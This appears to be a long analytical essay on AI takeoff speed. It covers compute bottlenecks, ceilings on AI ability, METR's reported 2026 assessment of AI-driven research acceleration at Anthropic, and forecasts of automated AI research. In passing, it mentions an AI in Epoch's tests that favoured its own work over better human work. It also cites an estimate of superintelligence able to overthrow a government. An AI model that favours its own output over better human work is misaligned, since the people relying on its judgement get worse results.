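Suppose training a model takes 95 units of compute and checking it takes 5, and AI improves only the training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 52.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Once training takes only 5 units, the total is 10, and eliminating the remaining training compute would only halve it. Because checking still takes 5 units, AI can improve overall efficiency at most twentyfold, however good its training methods become.

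Acceleration stops well before that limit. Overall progress speeds up only if a 1% gain in training efficiency speeds up further gains by more than 1% plus 0.01% for each percentage point of the total cost that comes from checking. Checking starts at 5% of the cost, so this threshold starts at 1.05%. If the feedback is 1.2%, progress accelerates until checking reaches 20% of the cost. By then the total has fallen to 25 units, a fourfold gain. In practice, acceleration would end sooner, because each improvement in training now does less for the whole process and so also for the next AI.

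The arithmetic resembles Amdahl's law, with compute in place of time. In both cases, improving the neglected part raises the limit, so a new spurt can begin if AI learns to improve the neglected process. A series of spurts could add up to a hard takeoff if they came close together, but there could be long gaps between them if AI needs a new ability for each process.

A spurt can also end because a process is close to perfect, as when kernels approach a chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boosts where results are easy to check, so the early gains may come from parts with little room left to improve. A laboratory that extrapolated from those gains would overestimate later progress.

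### Which ceilings are close?

A ceiling on AI's ability would rule out a hard takeoff only if it were near human level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible ceilings, from the limits of today's methods to those of intelligence itself. The minimum length of a round restricts how fast AI improves rather than how far it can improve.

Physical limits are almost certainly far above human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power. Ord points out that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. That limit might eventually matter to a superintelligence, but it would not affect a takeoff that lasts months.

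Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics allows. But Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If one copy can match a good researcher, the hardware limit on AI labour is well above the human level, although there may still be too few chips for experiments.

The upper limit of neural networks is harder to estimate. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than some other design using the same compute. Neural networks already beat people at optimising training code, so there is no general limit at human level, but there could be one for particular skills. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, AI would stop improving at choosing research directions before it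 matched the best people, and further progress would take a new idea comparable to the Transformer.

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off yet. That is weak evidence against a ceiling unless the ceiling is very close. On a standard S-curve, growth a tenth of the way to the ceiling is only 10% slower than it would be with no ceiling, a difference too small to notice in benchmark scores.

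In many occupations, a shortage of data or real-world feedback could limit progress before AI reaches human level. Training data leave out much of what people know from experience but never write down. Some knowledge, such as what a drug does over decades of use, also takes time to collect however clever the AI is. AI research has less of this problem because most of its experiments run on computers. The shortage is therefore more likely to slow recursive self-improvement than to stop it at human level.

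Some problems are intractable for any mind. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and even a perfect player can lose a game from a bad enough position. On such tasks, the best possible performance can be very close to human level. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could play no better. This would limit what a highly intelligent AI could do in the world, but there is no sign that finding better training methods is a problem of this kind.

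Recursive self-improvement might also stop early because the AI that starts it has some weakness, or because its systems become too large and complicated to keep improving. Ord includes both possibilities, and either could stop progress below human level or far above it. One example of the first, seen in Epoch's tests, is an AI that prefers its own work to better work by people.

### Room for a hard takeoff

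People who expect a hard takeoff can accept that a ceiling exists but argue that it is too far away to matter. Ord notes that a model of growth towards infinity could be accurate for only a short time and still describe a very large increase in ability.

A distant ceiling would delay a takeoff only slightly, as an ordinary S-curve shows. Suppose AI's research ability starts at human level and doubles every month at first, with growth slowing in proportion to how close ability is to the ceiling.

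| Ceiling, as a multiple of human level | Time to reach 5 times human level | Time to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 months | never |
| 1,000 | 2.3 months | 6.8 months |
| No ceiling | 2.3 months | 6.6 months |

A ceiling at a thousand times human level delays a hundredfold gain by less than a week. The reply is therefore correct about general ceilings. A ceiling at human level is unlikely, because evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and power it with food, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

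But a distant ceiling allows a hard takeoff without ensuring one. The example is fast because it assumes that ability doubles every month, which requires enough good ideas, tests and chips to sustain that pace. Single components, such as kernels, can also have close ceilings even when the ceiling on intelligence is far away. Ord adds that an explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence, so forecasts shouldn't assume that it would produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing AI.

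## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Until the autumn of 2026, nearly all the figures on how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an outside study based on unpublished data from one company, Anthropic. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

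### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

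The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis dates an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it fits on the same timeline as the released ones. METR then compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
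|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Each additional point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute, so going twice as fast means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. If effective compute used to grow tenfold in a year, it would grow a hundredfold at twice the pace.

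The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Changing those assumptions produces the wider range in the second row, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The team's overall judgement also relied on evidence it could not publish, and not all members agreed with that judgement.

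METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case part of the 1.9 reflects scores catching up with that ability. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a trend across all companies a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress. We can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right.

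The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. A lasting change of pace fits better once the internal models are included, and the estimate rises to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier.

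### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase. Taken literally, this means progress without AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that by 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

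The 80% is a subjective estimate. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. An earlier acceleration shows why the cause is hard to identify. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several changes had come within the same few months, including more compute for running models and more reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress whether people or AI systems found it.

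*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Even if METR is right, this is only weak evidence against the limits on experiment compute that worry economists. A laboratory with ten times the labour could still hardly tell whether the substitution parameter ρ was zero or −0.2, even though research has a ceiling only if it is −0.2.

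METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it soon might. So far, then, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping people.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list what it had seen but could not describe, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Without it, though, readers can check only the benchmark evidence, which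 alone is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one.

The redactions can hide a fair amount of information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

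The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That is plausible, but METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. The ratio would be smaller if recent progress were compared with Anthropic's fastest earlier period.

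### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her essay, she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

Overall progress depends on both the algorithms researchers improve and training compute. Compute has not grown any faster than before, so the whole increase has to come from algorithms. Suppose better algorithms and more compute each used to double effective compute twice a year, for four doublings in all. If overall progress is twice as fast, there are eight doublings a year. Compute still provides two, so algorithms have to provide six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had provided two thirds of the original progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two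 to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute as well as labour, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine as in the formula with ρ = 0, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, labour has to rise four to nine times.

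Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff numbers still grow at about their old rate, so the uplift, meaning the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output, has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may have reached about ten after several months of this, though it could be substantially more or less. That would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day, rather than nine extra colleagues, who would get in each other's way.

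Squaring is the weakest step because it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine. The table shows how much labour it takes to speed up algorithmic progress under different assumptions.

| ρ | Weight of compute | Labour for twice the pace | Labour for three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one half | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| 0 | one half | 4 times | 9 times |
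| −0.2 | one half | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| −0.5 | one half | 5.8 times | 42 times |
| 0 | two thirds | 8 times | 27 times |

The allowance for harder ideas also looks too small. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, λ and r are both 1, and progress has been 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency is then 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and the remaining ideas are 2.3 times as hard to find. Keeping up the pace now takes 5.7 times the usual research effort and, by the square rule, about 32 times the labour. If r is 2, it takes about 14 times the labour.

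A 32-fold uplift in labour is hard to believe while AI still can't do the most important work by itself. It seems more likely that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than in this example, that the boost from AI is more recent, or that AI has less than doubled the pace of progress. Cotra's general point still holds, because the uplift in labour has to be larger than the speed-up in progress as long as other inputs matter, but the figure of ten is much less certain.

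### Eight times as much code

Another way to estimate the uplift is to measure researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, also of METR, used this figure to estimate the uplift for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does not help with the other half, the simplest model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

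This result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work, because researchers shift their time. If code is a poor replacement, they cut coding to 17% of their time, so producing eight times the code means AI makes coding 23 times as fast. The time this frees for other work still gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, AI makes coding only about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.1.

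The larger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In a 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the range was wide. The estimated uplift falls to about two after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Some new code also does little for research. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project, which nobody would have written by hand. However, the estimate leaves out any help with reading, planning and writing, which could make it too low. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

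Labour uplift and overall speed-up are different quantities, which explains why an uplift of 2.8 appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement in April that AI-driven acceleration was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, that uplift makes research only about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

Reversing Cotra's first two steps puts the different estimates of uplift on one scale. The last two columns show overall progress relative to the old pace, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

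| Estimate of labour uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall, if algorithms supplied half of past progress | Overall, if they supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Kwa, spring 2026) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026) | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 (Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

Kwa's estimate fits the low end of METR's range, close to the figure for all developers. But it describes the spring, and the uplift may well have been higher by October, because code output per person was rising quickly. That output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

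### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

The two higher figures in the table come from asking Anthropic's employees. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, as METR found in 2025 when it randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. That trial is now out of date as a measure of AI, since it used models from early 2025 and the developers had little experience with them. Kwa notes that developers have since become so attached to AI that METR could not run a proper trial of the same kind. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because using a better model doesn't help people remember how long the work used to take.

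Even accurate timings can overstate the speedup when AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends four hours on ordinary work, which AI doesn't speed up, and four hours getting AI to build things that would have taken 76 hours by hand. That looks like 80 hours of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of ten. But if an hour of that extra work is worth only a twentieth as much as an hour of ordinary work, the day is worth 7.8 ordinary hours, slightly less than a day without AI. If it is worth a fifth as much, the true uplift is 2.4.

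Surveys have their own problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define precisely what its leaders mean by a speed-up, and suggests that a third party question the staff. "Four times as productive" could refer to finished tasks, hours saved or the value of the results, and these can differ several-fold. The October figure of 12 is weaker evidence still, because it comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji on the company's chat system. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra found it striking that the figure was so close to her own estimate of ten, but two estimates this uncertain can easily be close by chance.

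Self-reports can also make AI look less useful than it is. In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence.

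### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because AI could give research a one-off boost. Cunningham and colleagues derived a test for this in September. It multiplies three quantities, each measuring how strongly one link in the loop responds to the link before it:

1. The return to research, r.
2. The proportional rise in research effort when models score one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
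3. The number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a given proportion.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above one.

The calculation uses an r of 1 for the first quantity. For the third, models gain about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on the natural logarithm scale). The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which gives the threshold of about 15% per point.

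They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Gains compound from one point to the next, so the calculation uses a logarithm, ln(4)/16 = 0.087. The product of all three quantities is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so on these figures the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Reaching the threshold of 1 over the same 16 points would take a nearly twelvefold gain in productivity.

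Anthropic's staff reported that figure in October, but the polls were about people's own work. The test is based on total research effort, which includes experiment compute, so the new figures don't show that the loop has reached the threshold. If labour has half the weight, as Cotra assumes, a twelvefold uplift raises research effort only about 3.5-fold. The table repeats the calculation for several values.

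| Labour uplift over 16 points | Loop strength if labour is all of research effort | Loop strength if labour has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

The higher rows are also too generous because the October uplift came from newer internal models, which presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the difference is 25 points, the figure of 1.01 falls to 0.65. So even if the November claims about uplift are accurate, the loop has probably been too weak on average to sustain itself, provided r is close to one. If r were two, every figure in the table would double, and several would pass the threshold.

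An average over nearly two years may also understate how strong the loop is now. AI contributed little to research at the start of the period, so most of the gain must have come with the last few points of model improvement. If the uplift really rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, the loop was above the threshold during those months only if models gained fewer than about 3.6 points (if labour has half the weight) or about seven (if only labour matters). But the uplift figures for March and October come from different surveys with different questions, so part of the rise may not be real. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself.

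METR's result is less direct evidence about self-sustaining acceleration than it seems, because it compares two average rates. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the rate keep rising, so that models improved faster in the summer of 2026 than in the winter, by more than extra staff and chips could explain. The public scores are too imprecise to compare the two halves of the year, since even the whole-year estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR did see Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which would replace the least certain number in the calculation, but Anthropic redacted them, among other figures.

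## What the arguments imply for dates and durations

A takeoff forecast combines a starting date with a duration. Takeoff starts when AI takes over nearly all AI research, and forecasters usually estimate that date by extending current trends. The duration depends on how much faster research goes after that date, whether it then speeds up or slows down, how short a round of improvement can get, and how much AI can improve before it reaches a ceiling.

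The start and duration of takeoff aren't fully independent. If AI greatly speeds up research before taking it over completely, takeoff starts sooner. But the laboratory will already have used up many of the easy improvements, so full automation brings a smaller jump.

### A worked forecast

Suppose AI takes over a laboratory's research at the end of 2027. Until then, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, or doubled every 7.6 months. After the takeover, research goes eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes a little under a month. The table shows how long eight doublings, a 256-fold gain, would take on the same chips.

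| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Eight doublings | With at least two months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 5 months | 16 months |
| 1 | 1 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 18 months | 20 months |

The second column comes from the formula 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p measures how strongly the pace of research responds to extra AI labour. The table uses a p of 0.3, so doubling the labour makes research about 23% faster. Since the chips are fixed, r here is λ/β from Jones's equation multiplied by the weight of labour. Progress still accelerates only if r is above one.

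Without a minimum time per doubling, r determines whether takeoff is hard and takes five months or slow and takes a year and a half. If each doubling needs two months of tests, an r of 3 gives the same 16 months as an r of 1. A larger first jump doesn't shorten this either. With r at 1 and research going 32 times as fast instead of eight, the eight doublings would take two months without the tests but still 16 with them. Cutting the tests from two months to one would save eight months.

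Testing time therefore matters most in the forecasts that would otherwise be fastest. It adds eleven months to the fastest case in the table and only two to the slowest. For someone who expects two months of tests per doubling, it matters little whether r is 1 or 3.

A laboratory could avoid some of this delay. It could run one round of tests for every two doublings, which would halve the minimum time per doubling. It could also continue its research with the last approved system while it tests several newer ones in parallel. If r is 1 and each system needs two months of tests, the eight doublings would then take about ten months instead of 16.

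### Years of progress in a few months

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early forecast of this kind. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it built on Open Philanthropy's *Biological Anchors*, which compared the growth of training compute with guesses about how much compute a human-level AI would need. That method put human-level AI at about 2050, and an update moved the date to about 2040. Davidson also counted the help that AI gives to AI research, and estimated that AI would take about three years to go from a fifth of human jobs to all of them.

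Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts at full automation instead. At that point, each human researcher gives way to 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or assess legal risks. The simulation draws random values for four inputs:

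| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r when AI takes over | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Response of the pace to labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The range for the first speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed on average that such a workforce would make AI progress about five times as fast. Since Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, this implies that software progress alone would be about ten times as fast. A simple economic model gives 15 times. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate some of each other's work, and thinking 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI will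 probably have made the easiest improvements already.

That calculation gives labour and compute equal weight. If labour's weight is one third, the result falls from 15 times to about six. With equal weights and a substitution parameter ρ of −0.5, unlimited labour can speed up research at most fourfold, which rules out even the median of eight.

Davidson and Houlden base their median for r on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double this figure because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raise it further for improvements in post-training. They then reduce it to 1.2 because the number of chips no longer grows and returns usually worsen over time. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

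Forethought calls the distance to the ceiling on software improvement a massive remaining uncertainty. Training the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28 operations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. AI might also learn far more efficiently than people, for example by studying better material for much longer. Together, these differences leave room for software to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

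With every input at its median, r falls to one a sixth of the way through that distance, when training efficiency has improved roughly 70-fold. By then the pace has risen by at most about a third, and afterwards it falls. Most of the speed in the median case comes from the first jump, and very little comes from self-sustaining acceleration.

The full results show the same thing. Forethought defines a year of progress as the total AI used to gain in a year from software and extra compute together. Software alone must therefore improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one. The last column gives the chance that the first speed-up is large enough even if the pace stays constant afterwards. This chance follows directly from the assumed range of 2 to 32.

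| Amount of progress | Forethought's simulation | First speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same as the assumption about the first speed-up, because acceleration helps in some runs about as much as slowing hurts in others. The four-month results, which matter more for a hard takeoff, depend on acceleration and therefore on r and the ceiling.

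Forethought also tried two variations. In one, laboratories shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, which changes the results by only a percentage point or two. In the other, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in a single year to 32%, presumably because this version starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

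None of these versions sets a minimum time for tests. Forethought counts software as having doubled when the improvement is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers, and estimates that software has recently doubled every three months. Three years of progress in one year would then take 24 doublings. If each round of improvement needed two months of tests, only six rounds would fit in the year, and each would have to bring four doublings, a sixteenfold gain. Ten years of progress in the same year would take more than thirteen doublings per round. The simulation's faster results are therefore possible with slow tests only if a single round can bring gains this large.

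### When AI might take over the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the scenario's assumptions, in which AI can do all of a laboratory's coding by March 2027. It estimates a median of about a year from then to superintelligence, assuming no growth in training compute.

The group has since moved its forecast for the start of takeoff by years, both later and earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measurable predictions.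 At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to take over coding from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

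The required time horizon is largely a guess, so in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

METR's report on Anthropic in November changed them much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now think an automated researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the automated researcher:

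| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

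The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could give dates that are too late. But the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on METR's findings and on what Anthropic reports about itself. If AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.3, several of these dates would shift later together.

The February date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November had been below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. When they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's dates become later because the remaining runs show slower growth.

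Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated from the same Anthropic data on automated tasks. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. Mowshowitz reports that, by Todd's extrapolation, Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend implies, but they may include choosing research directions, which AI still does badly.

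### Where the forecasters disagree

Cotra gives one of the shortest forecasts, writing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration METR found compounds. This requires the feedback loop to be strong enough already to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it was only a little over half as strong as necessary. In that case, AI could keep research faster than before without continuing to accelerate it, and superintelligence would arrive later.

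Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says it would be surprising if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to very different dates. That seems a good reason to give a wide range of dates, since METR's own estimate of the current speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3.

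Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mostly because of what AI has done in mathematics. He argues that much of AI research consists of combining known ideas and testing them persistently, which AI already does well in mathematics. He gives the example of the Transformer, saying researchers had most of the ideas behind it two years before anyone put them together.

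Patel also expects automated research to fit as much progress into a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those two models came out about six years apart, so his estimate lies between the three years of progress to which Forethought gave a 57% chance and the ten years to which it gave 18%. The comparison with mathematics supports Patel's early start much better than this duration, because a proof needs little more than thinking and checking, while a training method also needs experiments on chips.

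Paul Christiano, who made the case for a slow takeoff in 2018, now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. The estimate comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November. It doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier view, because a takeoff that is slow by his test can still start early and go quickly.

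The clearest disagreement about duration is between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both trace the difference to whether better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and little new outside data, can keep speeding up research through many factors of ten. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove many of AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for so much data.

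Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, many years later than the other forecasts, but full automation is a more demanding milestone than automated AI research. Different views about duration can easily produce such a gap. If, at the end of 2026, AI still needs ten years of progress at the old pace before it can do every job, it would get there in 2036 at that pace and in 2031 at twice that pace. If AI took over its own research at the end of 2027 and then made ten years of progress in one, it would get there at the end of 2028. Two people who agree about what AI can do today could therefore give dates eight years apart.

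### How earlier forecasts turned out

People expected much slower progress only a year or two ago. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, described trends that would, in under a decade, let AI match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

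In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though slightly. What they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

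Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still often too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

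Todd attributes part of his error to his choice of trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

This record is a reason to expect earlier start dates, especially for anyone who assumes AI will return to an older, slower trend. It is a weaker reason to expect every aggressive forecast to come true. Overall, AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, although that scenario underestimated revenue. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

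The record also provides no test of forecasts of duration, because no laboratory has yet automated all its research and nobody has seen what happens to the pace afterwards. A forecaster who correctly predicted benchmark scores may have a good estimate of the start and still be badly wrong about r or the ceiling.

### How much time deliberate delays buy

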